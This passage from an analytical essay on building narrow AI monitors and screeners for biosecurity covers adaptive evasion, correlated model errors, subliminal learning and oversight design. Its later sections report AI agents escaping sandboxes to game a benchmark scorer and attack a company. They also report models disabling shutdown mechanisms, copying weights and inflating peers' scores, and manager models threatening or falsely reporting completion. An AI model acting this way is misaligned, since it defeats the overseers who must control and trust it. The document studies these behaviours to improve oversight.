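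On these figures, referrals after two reports look like the best starting point, with overlapping scopes for the few organisations that officials still suspect after an inspection. The threshold should depend on how damaging a false alarm would be in each domain. None of the four remedies would have corrected the decisions to wait in the Aum and Khan cases. A deadline might have helped, if it had required officials who received a combined alarm to act within, say, two weeks or explain to an outside body why they had not.

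### The record that would settle the question

Three famous cases cannot show how often threats cross mandates. To find out, researchers would need a record of what each authority knew, and when, about both detected and missed plots. The record would also need to include when the evidence first reached someone with the power to act. Assessors who did not know the outcomes would then judge whether any authority had enough evidence to act alone, and whether all of them together did. Narrow monitors would be enough if one authority usually had sufficient evidence, but if the evidence was usually strong only in combination, the systems would need referrals or something broader. Many cases like Khan's would suggest that governments should put more effort into acting than into detection.

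The record should also include innocent organisations that attracted suspicion. Without them, researchers could count the plots that a lower threshold would have caught, but not the false alarms it would have caused.

Much of this evidence is missing. Governments may keep successful detections secret, and failed attacks may pass unnoticed, as the anthrax release at Kameido did until investigators questioned Aum's members after the subway attack. *Anthrax revisited* says that Japanese authorities uncovered only a small part of Aum's anthrax programme and made only some of the evidence public. Interviews can fill some gaps, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews with former members. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the case is valuable partly because there are so few others to study.

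Governments could also run exercises in which a team plants traces of an invented project in several agencies' data and records who notices them and when. These exercises would test whether the systems can combine weak signs, but they would not show how often real plotters leave such signs, because the team decides where to put them.

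## Whether adaptive opponents force narrow detectors to become general

The calculations about weak signs assumed that a dangerous group would leave the same traces whatever the monitors looked for. A real group would try to find out what the monitors look for and then do something else. Another objection to the division is therefore that a detector that keeps up with such a group has to learn so much that it stops being narrow.

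Suppose a DNA-order screener compares each order with a list of known pathogens, and a buyer responds by ordering an unlisted sequence that does the same harm. The developers can add that sequence to the list, but the buyer can change the design again. So the developers train the screener to predict what a sequence would do, which takes broad knowledge of biology. The buyer then chooses sequences that also have innocent uses, so the screener has to judge the buyer's purpose, which takes knowledge of laboratories, companies and careers. Since buyers can invent a purpose, the screener also has to check the stated purpose against the buyer's other activities, perhaps in other fields. It is now close to a general investigator, although its objective is still to catch dangerous orders.

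The argument combines growth in a detector's ability, meaning what it can recognise or work out, with growth in its authority, meaning its mandate. A screener that learns more biology gains ability, but this does not automatically give it more authority, such as access to its customers' employment records.

### Spammers and a fixed filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models classification as a game between a classifier, which sorts cases into harmful and innocent, and an adversary, who can disguise the harmful ones but loses something by doing so. Its example is a spam filter that scores each email by its words. Some words raise the score, others lower it, and the filter blocks any email whose score passes a threshold.

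In the simplest version, a spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added to it. Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold and each well-chosen innocent word lowers its score by 0.5. The spammer then needs 12 extra words and gains 8 points overall. If each word lowered the score by only 0.2, the spammer would need 30 words and would not add them, because they would lose more points than the message gains. A fixed rule therefore becomes less useful when disguising a message takes fewer points than getting it through earns.

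Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one designed to account for spammers altering their messages, using 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones.

| What spammers could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

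The ordinary filter became useless once spammers could add words. A second filter recovered the whole loss by accounting for the chance that an innocent-looking message was disguised spam. It used only the same emails, with no new source of information, which is a problem for the argument that detectors have to become general. It did less well when spammers replaced words with synonyms, probably because replacing a suspicious word removes evidence that adding words leaves in place.

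The experiment gave the filter one advantage by assuming that each side knew the other's costs, which *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls unrealistic in security. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek drop the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and show how an attacker could learn enough about some simple filters to get past them. Their method helps the attacker, but the defender still has to guess what costs the attacker can bear.

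Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for several rounds, and it never settled. Spammers added words that looked innocent, which made those words look suspicious in the next round. After the spammers dropped them, the words looked innocent again. The researchers expect such filters always to need regular human intervention, and suggest letting people add new features, or kinds of evidence, as the game goes on. Some of those features could come from the same email, but others might require the filter to read something else.

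### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening began as a response to scientists making poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Within a few years, private developers had written screening software for gene-synthesis companies, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010.

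In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies that make DNA, like his own, screen orders. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack thinks the database comparison is becoming less reliable, because AI can help people design sequences that keep a dangerous function without closely resembling anything in the databases.

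Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether proteins redesigned with AI could evade screening. They used open-source AI tools to produce variants of proteins of concern, over 75,000 of them according to heise online's *Study*, and ran these through four commercial screening systems. Thousands passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the suppliers to improve the software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, as the trade publication GlobalSpec reports. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have worked as proteins.

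With updated databases and better-tuned methods, the screening software became better at judging sequences without gaining any information about the people placing the orders, much as the second spam filter did. But Wittmann and colleagues started from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre describes predicting entirely new proteins of concern as a significant future challenge, and developers would have few examples of those to learn from.

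American policy was already moving from checking whether a DNA sequence resembles a listed agent's to checking what it does. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the framework the White House issued in 2024 had two stages. The first compared sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with lists of controlled agents. The second, planned for 13 October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50 and added sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from no listed agent. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the new standard. A list is easy to administer because anyone can check it, but deciding what an unfamiliar sequence does takes expertise, and competent screeners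 may disagree.

The customer checks support the argument less than they first appear to. The 2010 guidance recommended them long before anyone could use AI to redesign a protein. A vaccine laboratory and a would-be attacker may order the same sequence, and analysing the DNA cannot then tell them apart. Companies would therefore need to know something about their customers even if attackers never adapted.

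### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a new policy, NSTM-6. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks it can lose federal funding for up to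 five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), noted that many benchtop machines already in use also fall outside the policy and that DNA can be altered without synthesising it from scratch. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry out its part.

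Congress could extend the duty to all gene-synthesis providers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for such a legal requirement. The bill had not become law when NTI wrote on 12 November.

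Screening in other countries matters at least as much. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. Better screeners don't help at suppliers that don't screen, so for now getting more suppliers to screen may matter more than improving the screeners.

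### From virus signatures to the whole machine

Computer security has faced adaptive opponents for longer. The first antivirus programs, in the late 1980s, searched files for signatures, which were short strings of code from known viruses. Around 1990, virus writers began to encrypt each copy differently, so that copies no longer shared a usable string. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious files inside a simulated computer until the virus decrypted its code. Later products monitored programs on the real machine for behavior such as altering many files at once.

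Some attackers then stopped bringing their own programs and used the administrative tools already installed on the machine. Such an attack may involve no malicious file, so the security software has to judge, for example, whether an employee has a reason to run a particular tool on a particular computer at three in the morning. Modern products, known as endpoint detection and response, therefore record programs, logins, file changes and network connections across an organisation's machines and look for patterns among them. This is much like the predicted shift from recognising a fixed object to judging people's purposes.

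These products also gained deeper privileges. An attacker who controls an administrator's account can often switch off an ordinary security program. On Windows, many companies therefore put part of their software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it starts early, can monitor almost everything and is harder to disable. But a mistake there can crash the whole computer, while a mistake in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

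On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a routine update to help its Falcon software recognise certain newly observed attacks. One of the new rules used a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many would not restart until somebody repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

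Falcon did this damage because its owners had given it authority over the whole machine so that it could do one task well. No attacker was involved, and Falcon had not expanded beyond that task. A guardian's threat-response system would probably need similar privileges on far more important networks.

### Ways to keep a detector narrow

The results from spam and DNA screening are good evidence for the reply that developers can retrain a detector on the same task. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody has to keep paying for this, since software that passes a test today may fail a year later. The CrowdStrike outage shows a less obvious risk. A narrow detector keeps up through frequent updates, but if it has deep privileges, each update could also break the machines it protects. Sending updates to a few machines first would limit the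 damage but leave the others exposed for longer.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show that retraining works indefinitely. A better test would give one screener only sequences and another both sequences and customer records, retrain both after each round, and let a red team adapt to each. If the sequence-only screener fell further behind every round, that would support the argument for broader detectors. The red-teaming NIST is due to carry out could provide some of this evidence.

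Secrecy can also help, because attackers adapt more slowly to a detector they cannot study. The funder Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. These two goals conflict a little, because the public can't easily judge screeners whose results are secret.

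Limits on physical supplies reduce the need for a highly capable detector. Even a well-disguised design remains a computer file until a company or a machine makes the DNA, and governments can control who sells the machines and require the machines to reject unauthorised jobs. A compute monitor benefits similarly because large numbers of advanced chips are hard to obtain. Malicious software has no equivalent limit, because attackers can copy it for almost nothing, and this may be part of the reason that computer security moved so far towards monitoring everything. Supply controls are weaker, though, when they don't cover every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers and warns that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries.

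Another option is to leave the hard cases to people, who already know about careers, companies and excuses. The software then only has to recognise that a case is hard. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a week, the software flags 1% of them and each flagged order takes 20 minutes to review. The reviews would take about 33 hours a week, which one employee could handle. If screening by function raised the share to 5%, the company would need just over four employees. Many DNA companies could afford this, but human review would be impractical for a response system that has to judge thousands of events a minute.

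Finally, a detector can have broad knowledge without broad powers. Like Drexler's translator, a screener that understands most of biology can still be limited to one small job. Apple applied part of this idea to computers in 2019, when it gave security products a way to observe activity on a Mac, and block some of it, from outside the kernel. Microsoft began work on something similar for Windows after the CrowdStrike outage. Security products that run outside the kernel can still monitor a great deal, but a mistake in one is much less likely to crash the whole machine.

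### Growth in ability and growth in authority

The changes in the two fields look different once ability and authority are in separate columns.

| Change | New ability | New authority |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening by function | recognises dangerous sequences that no list contains | can hold a wider range of orders |
| Customer checks | the company, usually through its staff, judges institutions and purposes | may ask who customers are and what they intend |
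| NSTM-6 reporting and machine locks | none needed | can alert the FBI directly and stop a benchtop machine from working |
| Running suspicious files in a simulated computer | sees through encrypted copies | none |
| Recording activity across an organisation | connects events and judges employees' behaviour | may read records of almost everything employees do on their machines |
| Running in the kernel | sees more and is harder to switch off | can interfere with the whole machine |

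In both histories, detectors became more capable, and adaptive opponents were clearly one cause. The evidence that opponents also caused detectors to gain authority is more mixed. In computer security, attackers who used legitimate tools created a need to watch employees, which seems hard to avoid. Attackers who switched off security programs gave companies a reason to move those programs into the kernel, but Apple's alternative suggests that this was partly a choice about how to build Windows.

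In DNA screening, the largest increases in authority came from officials. The White House gave screeners a duty to contact the FBI because it wanted flagged orders to have consequences. That was sensible, but screeners did not need this duty to recognise the variants that Wittmann and colleagues had made. In July 2026 the same government widened its rules on dangerous research, and no detector was involved. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a shift from a policy based mainly on lists of pathogens to one that may cover any biological agent capable of causing certain harmful outcomes. Institutions must now assess all their life-sciences research and monitor some work that the government does not fund.

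When a screener moves from checking orders against a list to assessing function, an increase in its ability can also widen its mandate without anybody approving the change. Anyone can inspect the boundary set by a list, but a boundary based on function depends partly on the screener's own assessments. If the screener starts to classify a common laboratory gene as a possible toxin, it will hold orders that no official meant it to hold.

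Designers can make this less likely by requiring different approvals for different changes. The screener's developers could update its knowledge of biology freely, provided that the updated version did not hold many more orders when tested on a sample of past ones. The legislature would have to vote before the screener gained access to a new kind of customer record or a new power to act. Officials would then have to make each extension of its authority openly, but the rules would not keep its abilities narrow. If developers adapted one general model for several detectors, the detectors could still share that model's mistakes.

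## Whether systems built on the same model are separate

The monitor, the screener and the response system would probably come from one foundation model, because training three from scratch would be very expensive. The developers could give the model different instructions for each duty or, for better results, fine-tune it for each one. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a single task, such as past DNA orders with the correct decision for each. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the model's original weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The three systems would then share most of their weights.

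Systems built on the same model may make the same errors, so that one threat gets past all of them. They may have the same dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way whatever the task. They may also recognise one another, meaning that each treats the others differently from outsiders. Shared errors make a guardian less reliable without expanding its mandate, but shared dispositions and recognition could expand it by leading the systems to cooperate in ways nobody authorised.

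### Independent programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared errors long before there were language models. In N-version programming, a method of making software reliable, several people write the same program separately. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they should fail together on only one input in a million.

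Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that each version was very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. In a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, the original paper rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem the programmers had been set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*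 that the critics had misdescribed it.

The programmers worked separately, so shared code does not explain the joint failures. A likely explanation is that some inputs are difficult for almost anyone, and people make similar mistakes on them. If so, separate teams building monitors for a guardian would also tend to miss the same difficult cases, even if their monitors shared no foundation model.

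### What a shared cause does to the odds

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once from one shared source. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that hits every system together, and that the rest are independent. If each of n systems fails with probability Q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

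βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of threats. If their misses are independent, all three miss a threat with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, the probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.04³, or about 1%, about 80 times as high.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three monitors all miss | Ten monitors all miss |
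|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Adding monitors hardly helps once they share even a small common cause of failure, because the first term of the formula does not depend on n. Developers can lower that term only by improving each monitor or making the monitors less alike.

The calculation applies most directly to monitors that check the same thing, such as the competing systems and critics that a defender might add within one duty. It applies to monitors with different duties only when one project leaves signs in several domains and the monitors share a fairly general weakness. For example, three systems built on one model might all accept a well-written explanation from a university too readily, so the same cover story could get an attacker past both the compute monitor and the DNA screener. The 1% figure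 also assumes that threats arrive at random. An attacker who found the shared weakness would use it every time, and the chance of a joint miss could then be close to 100%.

Tests can expose dependence more easily than they can establish independence. In 1,000 staged threats, three monitors with a 1% joint miss rate would all miss the same ten or so, whereas independent monitors would probably have no joint misses. But showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than 0.0125% would take about 24,000 staged threats with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. A system guarding against pandemics would surely be software of this kind.

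### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models across three datasets. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042. In the first, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third at random. The third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, also showed correlated errors.

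Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture (the basic design of the network) agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A government that bought its monitor from one company and its screener from another might therefore get two very similar systems without knowing it.

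Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the models' agreement is presumably correct, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. This result is therefore weaker evidence of shared errors than the results from the multiple-choice questions.

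Those questions do not supply a value for β either. A screener that can answer only "release" or "hold" has only one wrong answer to any order, so two screeners that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same order. A measure called error consistency captures this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

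Two independent monitors that each miss 5% of threats would give the same verdict on 90.5% of them. If a fifth of each monitor's misses had a cause shared with the other, they would agree on about 92.3%, which makes k about 0.19. For rare failures, k is close to β, so developers could use k to estimate the share of their monitors' misses that have a common cause.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and different architectures did not seem to be enough to prevent this. The models in both studies are much weaker than the leading models of late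 2026, whose mistakes will be even more similar if the trend has continued.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, but fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They did not establish that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

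But there is reason to expect such an effect, because a judge that would have made the same mistake has no way to notice it. This is a serious problem for the consent design. A reviewer built on the same model as the response system is likely to approve some of the mistakes it was added to catch.

### Dispositions that pass through training

Systems with the same base model may also acquire tendencies from one another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to the animal. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several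 OpenAI models and showed it in a smaller open model.

Cloud and colleagues generally found little or no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in the direction the other's have already moved. The numbers do not carry the preference in a form that an unrelated model can pick up. This supports using different base models more strongly than the studies of errors do, because switching base models removes most of this problem.

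Filtering the training data is less promising. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on ordinary sentences paraphrased by a teacher model with a favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, sometimes even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits form clusters, so a student may also become more likely to show a trait that is related to the teacher's but different from it.

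Suppose the monitor and the response system come from one model, and the developers fine-tune the response system on the monitor's old alerts. If the monitor has somehow become inclined to treat universities leniently, the response system could become lenient too, even though no alert mentions leniency and a person who read them all would find nothing wrong. This depends on the fine-tuning, since nothing in these experiments suggests that the response system would change merely by receiving alerts while in use. The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, and if that is right, developers may be able to avoid it by fine-tuning in another way.

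A disposition can also appear as a side effect of narrow training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also behaved badly on unrelated questions, giving harmful advice and saying that AI should dominate humans. They called this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe this misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity before the narrow training which questions it would answer badly afterward.

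This finding is a difficulty for the narrow proposal, which assumes that training a system for one duty has little effect on anything else it does. It also suggests that systems built on the same base model could go wrong in similar situations. If developers trained both the screener and the response system on flawed examples, the base model's existing tendencies might determine when each misbehaved. But Zhang and colleagues studied why misalignment varies, and did not test whether systems trained for different duties go wrong together.

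### Whether a shared disposition is a shared objective

Two systems can have the same disposition and still pursue different outcomes. Two companies bidding for the same contract both aim to win, but each is trying to prevent the other's success. Similarly, a monitor and a screener may both exaggerate their own results, but neither gains from the other's exaggeration. If they compete for one budget, this shared fault puts them in conflict.

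Systems built on the same model have a common objective only if they rank the same outcomes in the same order and act on that ranking. A preference for owls does not meet this condition, because a system can name the owl as its favourite animal without doing anything to bring about more owls. Emergent misalignment comes closer, since a model's statement that AI should rule over people at least describes an outcome that other systems could also pursue. However, making this statement in reply to a question is very different from working towards the outcome over many steps, and two such systems might differ on which AI should rule.

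Both effects show that systems with different objectives can still be alike in other ways, but neither shows that the systems have a common objective. A useful test would be whether one system gives up part of its own score to help another when it gets nothing in return. Bargaining would not explain such a sacrifice, but it could come from a common objective or from a general habit of helping.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

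AI agents made sacrifices of this kind in July 2026, though the circumstances make them hard to interpret. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack the company Hugging Face.

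Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They divided the work, a few assigned jobs to others, and together they reached some milestones that METR thinks no single agent could have reached, much as the patchwork AGI hypothesis would predict. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances to get information for the rest. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

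The incident is good evidence that separate sandboxes do not keep agents apart if the agents can find a way to communicate. It is much weaker evidence about narrow systems built on a common model. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model and 5% on another, so there was little basis for comparing agents that shared a model with agents that did not. The agents had many different tasks, but all the tasks came from one benchmark with one scorer, which gave the agents a practical reason to pool their work. A DNA screener and a compute monitor would not share a scorer. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The shared scorer or this training could explain the cooperation even if the agents did not recognise one another as copies of the same model.

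Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Systems with different tasks would not have the first reason, but they might still be inclined to help each other.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific instance of it lying but could not rule it out. They did not run the same analysis with another company's model, so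 it is unclear whether sharing a model caused these problems. An auditor of separate narrow AI systems could easily end up relying on a model that some of those systems also use.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at the University of California have tested more directly whether AI models protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their tests, in which a model had to assess another model's work or manage the server that held its weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but some inflated the other model's scores, copied its weights to another server or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records showed a good working relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often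 refused openly and argued that shutting the other model down was unethical.

The later conference abstract, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports some protective behaviour in all eight models it covers. The models protected cooperative peers more strongly, but they also protected uncooperative ones. The presence of a peer also made the models more likely to protect themselves. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one.

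A guardian's auditor might find a serious fault in the response system and understand that a truthful report would lead to that system's replacement. These results give some reason to doubt that the auditor would report truthfully. They come from invented scenarios about a fictional company, though the researchers also saw a Gemini model copy weights when they ran it in software that companies use to build agents.

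The results don't show loyalty among models of the same kind. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Later tests on four models support the first suggestion, because the models protected a human employee from dismissal about as strongly as they protected another AI system from shutdown. If the behaviour is a misplaced reluctance to harm a colleague, systems built on different models could have it too. The eight models came from six developers.

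AI systems can also treat one another harshly. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a benchmark in which a manager model supervises a subordinate that refuses to do a task. Every non-Anthropic manager model escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini models also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither. So Gemini models sometimes protect another model and sometimes threaten one, depending partly on their role. The difference between developers also suggests that buying systems from several of them would bring some variety in dispositions, though not necessarily better ones.

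### What different developers would change

The easiest way to meet Drexler's condition that the systems be diverse is to buy them from different companies. Figures from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this would help. In their larger group, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. A shared company added about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture about 8. Replacing a pair that shares both with a pair that shares neither would therefore lower agreement from about 54% to 40%. Chance alone would produce 12.7%, so about two-thirds of the excess over chance would remain. This is an average, and the statistical model behind it leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

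Different training data might remove more, but neither Kim nor Goel isolated its effect. Large developers probably use much of the same public text, and some train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. A government could require suppliers to disclose which base model they used and which models generated their training data. Disclosure would be especially useful against subliminal learning, since the transfer usually requires a shared base model.

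Buyers may also have to accept some loss of accuracy. If three leading models each miss 5% of threats, and 40% of those misses have a common cause, all three will miss about 2% of threats. Three less accurate but more varied models might each miss 8%, with 10% of those misses having a common cause, and all three would then miss about 0.84%. The varied set would be better at catching threats that all three models monitor, but worse at any duty where one model works alone.

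The most reliable way to get a different kind of error is to use something other than a language model for some duties. A program that compares DNA sequences with a list makes many mistakes, as the redesigned proteins showed, but it can't be swayed by a persuasive cover letter or form a view on whether the response system should stay in operation. Programs like this could do part of the screener's work and part of the monitor's. It is much harder to replace language models in the response system and its reviewer, which have to interpret new situations. Those two should at least be built by different developers on different base models.

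None of this deals with an auditor's general reluctance to harm colleagues. To counter that, designers could hide from the auditor that its reports might lead to a shutdown. They could also remove the names of systems from the records it reads. Both measures make the auditor's reports less informed, and a capable auditor might guess what had been removed.

### An experiment with different tasks

To find out whether a common base model matters for systems with different duties, researchers would have to vary the model while keeping everything else the same. They could build the monitor, screener and response system four times:

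- from one base model;
- from three base models by one developer;
- from base models by three developers;
- from three developers' models, with an ordinary program doing the screener's sequence checks.

Every version would have the same duties, scores and communication channels. None of the models should have been trained to collaborate, and nearly all the tasks should be possible to complete, so that the systems have little shared reason to cheat.

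The researchers would first stage 1,000 threats that leave signs in all three domains and count how many get past all three systems. They would then give the monitor a harmless trait, such as a preference for one equipment supplier, fine-tune the other two systems on its alerts, and check whether the preference had spread to them. Neither test requires the systems to do anything dangerous.

Recognition needs a third test, in which one system would find evidence that another had exceeded its mandate, and reporting it would lead to the other's shutdown. The researchers would tell the first system that the other was a copy of the same model, a different model or a person, or tell it nothing. They would sometimes give a false label, to separate the effect of the label from that of real similarity. About 200 trials in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in reporting from 90%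 to 80%. In other trials, a system could give up some of its own score to raise another's.

If systems with a common base model covered for one another or made sacrifices more often than the mixed sets, even without labels, giving them separate objectives would not be enough to make them act independently. If all four versions did so equally, the shared base model would not be the cause, and buying from different developers would not help. If almost none did, the main argument for using different models would be the risk of shared errors. Researchers would have to repeat the tests after each major update, because updating the base model would change all three systems in the first version of the guardian at once.

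## Whether pooled data undoes the separation

Even if the monitor, the screener and the response system came from different developers and never colluded, somebody who could read all three sets of records would learn things that none of the systems was authorised to find out. This is the mosaic effect, in which combining pieces of information reveals something that no piece reveals alone. A guardian cannot avoid it entirely, because detecting a threat from several weak signs relies on the same effect. Its designers have to decide how much combining to allow and who controls it.

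### What three sets of records reveal

Suppose a small company's scientists use the same user names to rent computing power and to order DNA.

| Records | About the company | About one of its scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It ran protein-design software for three weeks in March. | User k27 submits jobs from laptop 88. |
| Screener | It ordered parts of a bird-flu gene in April. | User k27 signs DNA orders with her full name. |
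| Response system | It began exchanging large files with a vaccine maker in May. | Laptop 88 connects from a cancer hospital's guest network every Tuesday. |
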